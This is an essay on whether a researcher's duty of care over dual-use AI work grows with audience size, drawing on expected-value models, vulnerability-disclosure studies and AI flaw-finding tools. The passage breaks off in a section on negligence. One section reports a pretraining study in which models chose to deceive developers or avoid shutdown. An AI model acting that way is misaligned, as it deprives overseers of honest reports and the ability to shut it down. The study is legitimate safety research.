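# Does a researcher's responsibility grow with the reach of their work? Publishing and deploying dual-use AI capabilities

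## What the question asks

Dual-use research can be used for harm as well as good, and enabling its good uses inevitably makes the harmful ones easier. The classic cases come from nuclear physics, and recent ethical discussion has centred on biology. In artificial intelligence (AI), the debate took shape in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text-generating model GPT-2 for fear of misuse (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). Much of that debate concerns how dangerous a result is and how much of it to release. This report instead asks whether a researcher with millions of readers owes more care over dual-use work than one with a handful.

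Suppose two people independently work out the same method for using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to find software flaws that an intruder could exploit. The method consists of written instructions and a short program. A company can use it to find and repair flaws in its own code, but a criminal can use it to break into the same code. One of the two is an unknown student with 200 readers, and the other is a well-known researcher with two million. They post identical instructions and programs on the same morning, both wishing to help defenders. To isolate the effect of the audience, suppose they also have equal skill, money and time. Does the well-known researcher owe anything that the student does not?

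*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveys 54 papers of roughly this kind, on AI agents that attack computer systems. The researchers acknowledged dual-use potential in 57% of the papers and reported a countermeasure in 15%, or 33% if general advice to defenders is included. Some may have taken precautions they didn't report, since 43% of the papers came without code, but the researchers did not say they had withheld it for security reasons.

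A method for finding software flaws is a harder case than a single flaw. Someone who finds one flaw can tell the company that maintains the program, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that the flaw can often be fixed within weeks and the fix spread through automatic updates. A method has no single owner to warn, and people can keep using it to find new flaws.

### What makes research dual-use

Definitions of dual use compete. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, sorts them into four: a newspaper sense (research for humanity's benefit that leads to disaster in the wrong hands), a civilian-and-military sense, the legal sense in the European Union's export rules, and a sense that turns on good and bad purposes. The civilian-and-military sense fits the software method badly, because a criminal who locks a hospital's computers for ransom does harm without any army's involvement. Good and bad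 purposes fit better, and the philosopher Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013), gives that idea a more exact form. A "dual-use problem", in his terms, arises whenever four conditions hold:

1. Someone must choose among at least two alternatives, and the choice will affect whether a scientific output (a finding, say, or a device) comes into being or how widely it spreads.
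2. People could use that output in both good and bad ways.
3. Any alternative that makes the good use more likely, compared with some other alternative, also makes the bad use more likely.
4. Given this trade-off and the other moral considerations that bear on the choice, it is unclear which alternative is right.

Douglas reached this wording by widening the older dual-use dilemma, in which a scientist has exactly two options. He wanted it to cover policymakers, who may be choosing a rule for a whole field. He also wanted to include options between publishing and silence, such as releasing part of the work or restricting who gets it. Finally, he wanted to allow for considerations unrelated to use, such as an earlier promise or respect for free speech.

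The software method has good and bad uses that can't be separated, whoever posts it. But the size of the audience may affect whether the right choice is unclear. If the student has 200 readers, posting may be plainly fine, but with two million the answer could be much less obvious. Hähnel similarly observes that some research results become dual-use goods only once they have spread. An author's audience may therefore affect whether there is a dual-use problem at all, before anyone asks how much care the author owes.

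*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines a related term, information hazard, as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An information hazard need not have the good uses that a dual-use result has by definition. The term also fits some AI systems only loosely, because a service that lets people run a method without seeing how it works can enable harm while spreading very little information.

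Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how the information travels, and four of his types apply to the software case. The program is a data hazard, a specific item that is useful as it stands. The news that a language model can find such flaws is an idea hazard, since a capable reader can work out the rest. Pointing people to the post is an attention hazard even if the content was already public, because it saves an attacker a long search through countless ways to do damage for the promising ones. An author whom others emulate can be a template hazard. The attention and template hazards depend much more on who the author is than the data hazard does, since the program works the same whoever wrote it.

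### Publishing, deploying and publicising

Publishing a result means making it available as a paper, code, or model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Deploying a system means running it so that others can use it, usually through a website or a programming interface. Publicising a result or system means drawing attention to it, whoever produced it.

Developers keep more control over a model when they deploy it as a hosted service than when they publish its weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with suitable hardware can download published weights, keep them, and run them without monitoring. A provider that hosts the model can monitor requests, limit their rate and block users. The paper also distinguishes between availability and accessibility. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, and anyone who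 accepted the licence could download them. But few people could run the model on their own machines, because it needed at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 by the paper's early-2025 estimate. With a hosted chat interface, the provider keeps the weights, but people with no technical training can use the model.

Publicising a result may change who reads it, although it makes nothing new available and so looks like the lightest of these acts. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly share new AI papers with their large followings on X. The researchers matched each shared paper with another from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by similarly established authors. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki the figures were 31 and 12. In the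 939 pairs with available review scores, peer reviewers had rated the shared papers and their matches about equally, so a difference in quality probably does not explain the whole gap.

That is decent evidence, but it has limits. The study is observational, and Weissburg and colleagues cite earlier randomised trials that found no significant link between tweets and citations. Citations also measure uptake among scholars, so they miss use by attackers, who don't cite papers.

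In the software case, different people can perform the acts. If the student posts the method and the well-known researcher only shares the link, the student has published it to 200 readers and the researcher has publicised it to two million. The later definition in Douglas (2014), *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, covers spreading existing knowledge more widely as well as creating new knowledge, so both may face a dual-use problem under it.

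### The parts of reach

A follower count is a crude measure of reach. Five things can vary separately:

- How many people or systems the work gets to. Two million against 200 is a ratio of ten thousand to one, although followers are not all readers and few readers will ever run the program.
- Who they are. As a system gains reach, Solaiman and colleagues observe, the people who can benefit and the potential malicious actors both increase. Nothing guarantees that they increase in proportion.
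- How usable the content is to them. Shevlane and Dafoe list outputs from basic insights through code and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. They argue that a publication helps most those who are capable enough to apply it but not capable enough to discover it alone, and a finished tool brings in less skilled people.
- How far others copy the author. If the well-known researcher posts attack code without warning anybody, younger researchers may take that as the way things are done. The student sets an example for very few.
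- How hard the work is to recall. A provider can switch off a hosted service. An author who deletes a post cannot delete the copies, and two million readers will probably have made more of them than 200.

These measures of reach can conflict. In a variant of the case, the well-known researcher posts a vague summary, while the student posts the finished program to 200 readers who are members of a criminal forum. The researcher still reaches ten thousand times as many people, but the student may have given the method to more people who intend harm, and in a form they can use.

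### Stakes, duty and blame

When people say a choice carries great moral weight, they may mean that a lot depends on it, that the person making it has a demanding duty, or that the person deserves severe blame for getting it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) similarly distinguishes judgements of states of affairs as good or bad, of actions as right or wrong, and of responsibility and blame. The stakes of a choice are the good and harm that depend on it, weighted by their probability. The most important duty in dual-use work is the duty of care, which requires people to look for foreseeable harms from their actions and take reasonable steps against them. Blame is what a person deserves for failing in a duty.

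Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, takes over from Robert Nozick and David Brink a formula that shows how duty and blame connect:

B ∝ D (= W × R)

The fitting degree of blame, B, is proportional to what the person deserves, D. D is the product of how wrong the act was, W, and how responsible the person was for it, R, which ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong overall, while someone who offers an excuse admits the wrong but claims a lower R.

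Suppose that before publishing their posts, both authors take every reasonable step: they run the method on widely used programs, warn the maintainers, and wait for the repairs. An attacker later uses the method anyway. Far more depended on the well-known researcher's choice, but neither author did wrong, so W is zero for both and neither deserves blame.

Suppose instead that neither author warned anyone, and grant for the sake of argument that the larger audience makes the researcher's failure the graver wrong. The researcher, though, had a trusted colleague's assurance that the warnings had gone out, while the student did not care. With numbers chosen only for illustration, W = 8 and R = 0.25 give the researcher a score of 2, and W = 3 and R = 1 give the student a score of 3. The student deserves more blame for the lesser wrong. (Tiffany cautions that nobody can calculate deserved blame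 with this kind of precision. The example needs only the direction.)

Philosophers disagree about whether the harm an act causes affects how much blame a person deserves. Suppose the researcher and the student both post carelessly, and an attacker happens to pick up the method from the researcher's post but nobody does from the student's. Michael Zimmerman, whose view Tiffany discusses, holds that the researcher is to blame for more things, but not to a greater degree. Tiffany argues that the harm an act actually causes can make the act worse and the person who did it more blameworthy.

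The dispute arises partly from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Control Principle, that people are morally assessable only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. This principle is hard to apply to audience size, because a large audience usually comes from a mixture of effort and what Thomas Nagel called circumstantial luck, which is luck in the situations in which a person has to act. For example, a researcher may have gained half their followers through a recommendation algorithm and the rest through ten years of trying to attract them.

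Whether the well-known researcher *owes* more is a question about duty. High stakes may justify a more demanding duty, but showing that they do takes an argument. The size of a harm and the anger that follows it can't settle the question alone.

### Four candidate answers

One answer is that everyone has the same duty. A rule such as "warn the maintainers before you post" binds the student and the researcher equally, whatever the size of their audience. The shared duty could be strict or almost nothing. Douglas uses the term full scientific isolationism for the view that nobody who decides about research is morally required to assess the likely uses of the knowledge. He argues against this view by comparison with arms manufacturers and makers of household chemicals that can go into illicit drugs, since most people expect both to consider misuse. The comparison supports a duty to consider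 misuse but doesn't establish whether that duty is equal for everyone.

On another view there is a single duty, which requires more when the stakes are higher. All drivers must take care, but the driver of a petrol tanker has to do more to meet that requirement. One way to measure the stakes is the expected-value procedure, which Douglas illustrates with a hypothetical influenza study. For each option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. The well-known researcher then owes more only to the extent that more is likely to depend on the post. If the two million followers are film fans who will scroll past it, the difference almost disappears.

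Influence might also create duties beyond those that come from the stakes of a particular post. Archer, Alfano and Dennis argue this about celebrities in *On the Uses and Abuses of Celebrity Epistemic Power*. Epistemic power is the power to influence what other people believe, know and attend to, and celebrities have a lot of it because so many people pay attention to what they say. The paper argues that this gives them a duty not to undermine trust in authoritative sources, and an imperfect duty (one that leaves room to choose when and how to act on it) to help correct an unjust distribution of attention. It deals with misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas the software method works as claimed, so anyone defending this answer has to show that the argument also applies to true information. If it does, the researcher could have duties that the student doesn't, even in a month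 when neither posts anything.

The remaining answer is that responsibility moves to institutions as reach grows. An employer, a journal, a funder or a government would take over part of the decision, because no individual should make a choice of that size alone. Williams-Jones takes a similar but milder position in *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026). He argues that researchers, institutions, funders and governments share responsibility for dual-use research, because none of them can oversee alone how others will use knowledge once it moves to new settings. He adds that sharing the responsibility does not diminish it. If responsibility did move to institutions, the well-known researcher would have to hand over part of the decision, while the student would keep all of it, because 200 readers give no institution a reason to step in.

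## How a larger audience changes expected harm and benefit

If the well-known researcher owes more because more depends on the post, it helps to estimate how much more. Douglas's influenza example is a simple starting point. A scientist is deciding whether to investigate how a flu virus could come to spread through the air between people. The knowledge has a 0.5 probability of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 0.05 probability of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. Douglas assumes that each can happen at most once, that nothing else matters morally, and that nobody else will make the discovery, so there will be no vaccine and no attack if the scientist drops the project.

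The project has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 5,000 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −100,000 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −95,000 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 |

(Douglas's chapter prints the last product as 0.5 × 0.05, which is a slip, but his figure of 0.475 is correct.)

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives 2,375 − 2,500 − 2,375 + 0 = −2,500. The project therefore leads to an average net loss of 2,500 lives, while dropping it leads to none, so dropping it has the higher expected value. Although the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack, the attack would kill twenty times as many people as the vaccine would save.

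### Adding an audience

Douglas takes the 0.05 as given. In practice, the chance of an attack depends partly on how many people learn how to carry one out. The extension below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the scientist already has the result and is deciding whether to publish it to N readers. Each reader has the same small probability p of misusing it, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them misuses it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is

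1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the vaccine's probability stays at 0.5, which gives an expected benefit of 2,500 lives, and p is one in a million. With 10,000 readers, the chance of an attack is just under 1%, and publishing saves about 1,505 lives on balance. With 100,000 readers, the chance is 9.5%, and publishing leads to a net loss of about 7,016 lives. With a million readers, the chance is 63%, and the net loss is about 60,700 lives. Expected harm equals expected benefit at roughly 25,300 readers. Douglas's figure of 5% for the chance of an attack corresponds to about 51,300 readers.

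Expected harm grows more slowly than the audience, though. The first reader adds 0.1 expected deaths, but the millionth adds less than 0.04. Beyond ten million readers, each new reader adds almost no expected deaths, because somebody in an audience that large will almost certainly carry out the attack anyway. In this model, an author gains a strong reason for caution when their audience grows from 10,000 to a million, but hardly any when it grows from ten million to a hundred million.

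This levelling off depends on the assumptions. For example, the benefits may grow with the audience too. Suppose that each reader has a one in ten thousand chance of developing the vaccine, instead of its probability being fixed at 0.5. Publishing to 200 readers then saves only about 79 lives, because probably none of them will develop it. A larger audience strengthens the case for publishing up to about 16,000 readers, when publishing saves about 2,400 lives. Beyond that the net benefit falls, and it turns negative at about 51,000 readers.

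Harms may also recur and add up. Criminals can repeatedly use the same method to break into software. If every misuse does the full damage regardless of how many came before it, each additional reader adds 0.1 expected deaths, and the expected loss does not level off as the audience grows.

Finally, readers' chances of misusing the result may not be independent. Suppose nobody knows yet whether the altered virus would survive outside a laboratory, and there is a 10% chance that it would. If it would, each reader has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing the result; otherwise, nobody can misuse it. The average probability per reader is still one in a million, but the chance of an attack can never exceed 10%, so the net loss stops at 7,500 lives.

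The table shows the net number of lives that publication saves under each assumption:

| Readers | One attack at most, fixed benefit | Benefit grows with readers | Harms add up, fixed benefit | Misuse depends on a shared fact, fixed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +2,480 | +79 | +2,480 | +2,480 |
| 10,000 | +1,505 | +2,166 | +1,500 | +1,548 |
| 100,000 | −7,016 | −4,516 | −7,500 | −3,821 |
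| 1,000,000 | −60,712 | −58,212 | −97,500 | −7,500 |
| 10,000,000 | −97,495 | −94,995 | −997,500 | −7,500 |

Readers can also influence each other in a more dangerous way, by imitating attacks. If each attack prompts half an imitation on average, and each imitation does the same, the expected number of attacks doubles (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). This doubles the expected damage if harms add up, but makes no difference if only one attack can happen.

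For the method for finding software flaws, both benefits and harms probably grow in proportion to the number of readers. Suppose each reader has a one in a thousand chance of using it to prevent $10,000 of damage, and a one in a million chance of using it to steal $5 million. Each reader then adds $10 of expected benefit and $5 of expected harm. The expected benefit is greater at any audience size, so publishing is the right choice for both the student with 200 readers and the researcher with two million.

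The size of the audience does affect how much care is worthwhile. Suppose either author could halve the misuse, without losing any defensive use, by spending $5,000 worth of time removing the parts of the program that only an intruder needs. This would prevent $2.50 of expected harm per reader, or $500 in total for the student and $5 million for the researcher. The researcher should plainly do the work, but for the student it would cost ten times as much as the harm it prevents. This is the clearest way in which expected value supports the view that a single duty of care requires more when the stakes are higher.

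### What publication does for attackers and defenders

The model doesn't explain why a reader would be more likely to prevent damage than to cause it. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for this, the offence-defence balance of knowledge, which compares how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, and leave economic growth, scientific progress and other general benefits of openness for a separate assessment.

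On the attackers' side, much depends on whether they would obtain the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves or hear of it from other attackers. If so, publishing adds little. (Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument that another researcher would soon publish the same thing, and tell authors to choose the policy that they would want the whole field to follow.)

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow and understand research, and whether the publication contains everything they need or only one of many parts. It also depends on how easily they can use defensive knowledge to attack. For example, someone who knows how a detection system works may be able to evade it.

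Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge, or at least know about the danger. If they don't, the benefit of telling them depends on how many people will start working on a solution and whether a good one exists. A shallow weakness may be easy to fix, while one built into a system's basic design may have no fix. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, or the attack may overwhelm any defence. Even a good solution may be slow to spread. The owner of a website can fix it in one place, but changing people's habits or the locks on their doors takes the cooperation of many people.

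A larger audience affects only some of these factors. It raises the chance that an attacker will find the work and the chance that someone able to build a defence will, but it can't produce a defence where none is possible. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, so in security terms each extra reader could only add to the risk. When the work describes a flaw in a popular program, however, a large audience may well include the people who can fix it.

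#### The analogy with software security

AI researchers have often borrowed their arguments for openness from software security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later released a language model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they made openness more important. As in information security, he said, researchers need access to the tools to guard against the dangers.

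Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the analogy with software vulnerabilities holds. A software patch is quick to write and distribute, and it removes the flaw completely. But AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched.

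Detection cannot fully prevent the misuse of AI-generated text and speech. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect such text. When they used their detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless they also trained the detector on many of those articles. Even if a detector could recognise an artificial voice, using it might mean monitoring telephone calls, paying for a lot of computing and accepting false alarms.

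Some defenders are large technology companies that employ many AI researchers and may work out the important idea on their own, which many attackers could not do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make security worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on a handful of examples from text and speech, with no measurements of misuse. Withholding also hinders defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that 36% had no usable open code. Well-meaning engineers then have to rebuild an attack before they can test their defences against it, and a malicious reader may benefit from the delay. Publishing less code may therefore not always favour defence, although the finding is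 about code availability, not actual attacks.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI systems that look for software flaws fall between the two sides of this comparison, because the method comes from AI research but the targets are programs that somebody can patch. In 2026, economists had a chance to see what happens when defenders get such a system first.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited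 within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%.

The share of flaws exploited fell by more than half only because the total more than doubled while the number exploited stayed the same. This is good evidence that the additional disclosures did not lead to more attacks, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Most of the decline came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure, which is consistent with defenders reaching flaws before attackers did. But Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

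Project Glasswing is also weak evidence about wide release, because access was narrow and the firms with the model were the ones able to fix what it found. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Anthropic gave the capability to recipients with unusually large resources for finding solutions and an easy way to spread them. A post to two million strangers would reach a very different mix of people.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, are more pessimistic about openly available hacking agents. They argue that the developer of such an agent has no single owner to warn, and also can't know who will use it because it requires so much less skill than before. They expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, even if cheap testing later helps organisations that can't afford it today.

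The evidence on defenders varies with their resources. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, identified 423 security fixes in April 2026, against a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. The much smaller cURL project maintains a data-transfer tool used on billions of devices. In 2025 it received a record number of security reports, but the share that were valid fell to 5%, from a long-run 15%, and in early 2026 it stopped paying for reports. The quality of AI-assisted reports then improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones. Large firms in Mosk's study kept up with the extra discoveries, but a few maintainers can run out of time even when every reader who reports a bug means well.

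The analogy with software security seems to hold best when a capability goes first to organisations that can make and distribute repairs. It weakens as the audience widens to include people who can find flaws but can't fix them.

### Attacks after disclosure

Older research on individual security flaws comes closest to a direct test of publicity. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that discoverers announced to everyone at once with flaws they first reported privately, using a log of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The data came from 2006 and 2007, according to a course summary by Bhattacharya.

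Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the firms, but the total volume of attacks stayed about the same. In an article for the LSE Business Review, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), the two researchers write that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner but also ended sooner. They infer that publicity led defenders to act sooner, and that attackers then moved on.

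Publicity therefore helped both attackers and defenders, as expected under the offence-defence framework. It helped attackers more when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because security staff were too busy to respond. This finding may matter more in 2026 than it did in 2007, because AI systems now uncover so many flaws. Ransbotham and Mitra add that poorer or less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm, which a total count of attacks would not show.

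*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises work by Bilge and Dumitraş, who used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That figure is the upper end for a small group of flaws that attackers were already using, so it would be a mistake to apply it to an ordinary publication.

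Nobody reports attacks on most flaws. The security company VulnCheck (2026) confirmed attacks on only about 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025, even though public exploit code increased significantly that year. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found public exploits on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, for 2.5% of catalogued flaws. It also found that the gap between a flaw's publication and its exploit narrows each year. A typical post about a flaw probably does very little harm. Most of the expected harm comes from a small minority of posts, just as it comes from a small minority of readers in the audience model.

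Defenders also use exploit code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a way to turn published attack programs into rules for detecting the attacks. For 33 of the flaws it evaluated, a Python attack program had been public for a median of 22 days before the first detection rule was published. Defenders could have used the program to build a rule sooner, but in the meantime attackers had a working program that no published rule detected.

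Much of the data on when attacks begin is poor. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are getting faster. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,756 dates of first exploitation from public sources and found that most were the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw. Of these dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a large batch, so the attacks had begun earlier, often by years. In their own first measurement, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were the dates on which somebody had published exploit code. A study with that error would find that attacks coincide almost perfectly with the publication of exploit code, because it would use the same date for both.

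These studies compare public with private disclosure, or the period before disclosure with the period after it. None compares a famous author with an obscure one. They also concern specific flaws in existing programs, whereas a research paper that describes a general method usually takes longer to apply. The studies support the modest claim that telling everyone at once speeds up both misuse and defence, but they don't show how much a further million readers would add to either.

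### Prominence and attention

Research on public figures compares audiences of different sizes, though not for dual-use science. *Types, Sources, and Claims of COVID-19 Misinformation* (Brennen, Simon and colleagues, 2020) analysed 225 English-language items that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading between January and March 2020. Politicians and other public figures made 20% of the claims but drew 69% of the social media engagement, as the Media Diversity Institute reported. On average, a claim from a public figure therefore attracted about nine times as much engagement as one from anyone else.

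The ratio shows how unevenly attention can fall, but not that prominence caused all of the difference. Public figures may also have made more interesting claims, and fact-checkers may be more likely to check claims that are already popular. Engagement also includes responses from people who disagree. The comparison with dual-use research is imperfect too, because these claims were misleading, whereas a dual-use result is dangerous because it works.

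A famous person can also change what people do with true information. Archer and colleagues cite a study by Desai and Jena, who observed a 64% rise in genetic testing for breast cancer among American women in the two weeks after the actor Angelina Jolie published an article about her own test. Her case resembles that of the researcher who only shares the student's link, because she didn't invent the test or make it newly available. For a research result, the equivalent would be a rise in the number of people who run the code. But booking a medical test is much easier than carrying out an attack, and the women had a strong personal reason to act.

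Publicity can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard even when it conveys no technical detail. The best-known example is a 1999 memo on chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. The journalist Alan Cullison obtained it on a computer in Kabul and published extracts in *The Atlantic* in 2004. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his organisation became aware of these weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly voicing concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials.

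The people who voiced that concern were presumably trying to protect the public. Al-Zawahiri concluded from their warnings that the weapons were within reach and that his enemies feared them. A credible speaker with a large audience conveys both points far better than an unknown one. In the audience model, the warnings raised p, the chance that a given listener would try, without teaching anyone a method.

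One memo can't show how often this happens. Al-Zawahiri may have been mistaken about where his interest came from, and al-Qaeda might have considered the weapons a year later without any prompting. Silence would also have done harm, because governments prepare for threats that people talk about. Still, the memo is evidence against the assumption that an announcement is harmless if it leaves out the instructions. If the well-known researcher writes that anyone with a chatbot and a free afternoon can now break into hospital computers, that claim could do harm even if no program is released with it.

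### When the readers are language models

Published text also reaches AI systems, because developers train language models on it. Some researchers worry that papers and stories about misbehaving AI could teach models to misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards.

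The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. For the remaining two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

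| Training text | Harmful choices, topics covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples increased harmful choices by six percentage points on the topics they covered, but not on other topics. After further training to turn the raw model into a helpful assistant, the model with bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make harmful behaviour easier to train away later. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, an increase persisted after the further training.

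The documents added in this experiment came to more than five billion tokens, with about 2,780 bad examples for each test question, which is far more than any single author writes. A popular paper might prompt thousands of summaries, arguments and stories, so a well-known author could contribute more text than they wrote themselves, but the experiment did not measure this. The researchers also trained each version only once, because of the cost, and tested the models with two-option questions instead of real tasks.

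The results give a prominent author little reason to stop writing about AI misbehaviour. Filtering out text about AI helped, but adding examples of good behaviour helped far more. Many of those examples described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. If an author's influence on future models is a concern, describing how a system should behave seems better than keeping quiet about how it might fail.

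### Objections to the calculation

Even with all this evidence, the probabilities are still very uncertain. Douglas discusses this uncertainty as one of six objections to the expected-value procedure. He asks how much of the procedure would remain if the objections were right, rather than trying to refute them.

The audience model's result depends heavily on each reader's chance of misusing the work, which is uncertain. If that chance is one in a million, the balance between expected harm and benefit reverses at about 25,300 readers. At one in 100,000 it reverses at about 2,500, and at one in ten million at about 253,000. None of the studies described above could distinguish between these probabilities for a new AI method. Douglas replies that the best available estimate is still worth making, as long as people treat it as an imperfect guide. They might, for instance, prefer an option with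 a slightly lower expected value if its outcomes are better understood. That seems right, but it means that an author who calculates a narrow balance in favour of publishing has learned very little about whether to publish.

The procedure also needs a common scale for comparing outcomes, and there may not be one. Counting lives ignores illness, lost privacy and who bears the harm. Douglas suggests using the best available measure, such as years of life adjusted for health, and then asking whether anything it omits should change the decision. In the software case, this would mean adding up the money first and then considering separately that the victims may be hospitals. It is unclear how much weight to give such considerations, but Douglas points out that every other approach has the same problem.

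People also exaggerate risks that come easily to mind and risks to themselves, and they tend to underestimate harms that affect large numbers of people. An author with two million readers may be especially prone to underestimating harm, since two million doesn't feel ten thousand times as large as 200. Douglas answers that relying on intuition wouldn't remove these biases and might hide them, whereas writing the numbers down makes the biases easier to spot. If people are known to underrate disasters, they could deliberately give the worst outcomes extra weight.

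Careful calculation takes time, money and expertise, and sometimes the better decision isn't worth them. Douglas would let people use simple rules in easy cases, or leave the assessment to a committee that can do it more efficiently. He relies on a distinction between what makes an act right and how people should decide what to do. An act could be right because it has the highest expected value, even if calculating expected values is a poor way to find it.

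Assessing a post takes about the same effort whether 200 people or two million will read it, but the consequences of a mistake are usually far greater with the larger audience. The student with 200 readers can reasonably follow a rule of thumb, such as publishing unless there is a clear risk of misuse, but the researcher with two million has less excuse for doing so.

The other two objections challenge the idea that the act with the highest expected value is always right. One is that how a person contributes to a harm may matter, for example whether they cause it themselves or enable someone else to cause it. The other is that it may be reasonable to avoid risk even when doing so lowers expected value. Douglas imagines a publication with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 and an independent 50% chance of one worth −100. Publishing and not publishing both have an expected value of zero,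 yet many people would think it right not to publish, because that avoids a one in four chance of a net outcome of −100. He suggests keeping expected value as the default and adding a penalty for risk if there is a sound argument for one.

Penalizing risk could count more heavily against the well-known researcher than against the student. Suppose harms add up, and whether anyone can misuse the method depends on a shared fact, as in the last column of the table of net lives saved. With the researcher's two million readers, there is a 90% chance of no attacks and a 10% chance of about twenty. With the student's 200 readers, there is about a one in 5,000 chance of a single attack, and almost no chance of more. The expected number of attacks per reader is the same, but only the researcher risks causing a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks twenty attacks are more than twenty times as bad as one therefore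 has a reason to ask more of the researcher, beyond the difference in expected harm.

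## What a researcher must foresee, and what is owed when reach exceeds the forecast

An author can weigh the expected harm of a post only after noticing that it could do harm. Some authors never consider the possibility, while others see the danger and post anyway. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Heather Douglas (2003) argues that scientists can deserve blame in both cases. She holds that scientists are responsible for the results they intend and for some they don't, because everyone is.

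She takes her terms from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one without realising it but should have realised. Suppose you burn the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to your neighbour's land. You were negligent if you never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if you thought about it and lit the fire anyway. Speeding through a city for fun is an unreasonable risk, but speeding to get an injured person to hospital may be reasonable.

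Feinberg describes several forms of negligence, and a researcher can commit any of them when judging the audience for their work. They may weigh the risk in a hurry, using a follower count from two years ago. They may avoid looking at figures they suspect will worry them. They may think hard and still judge badly, or it may never occur to them to ask who will read their post.

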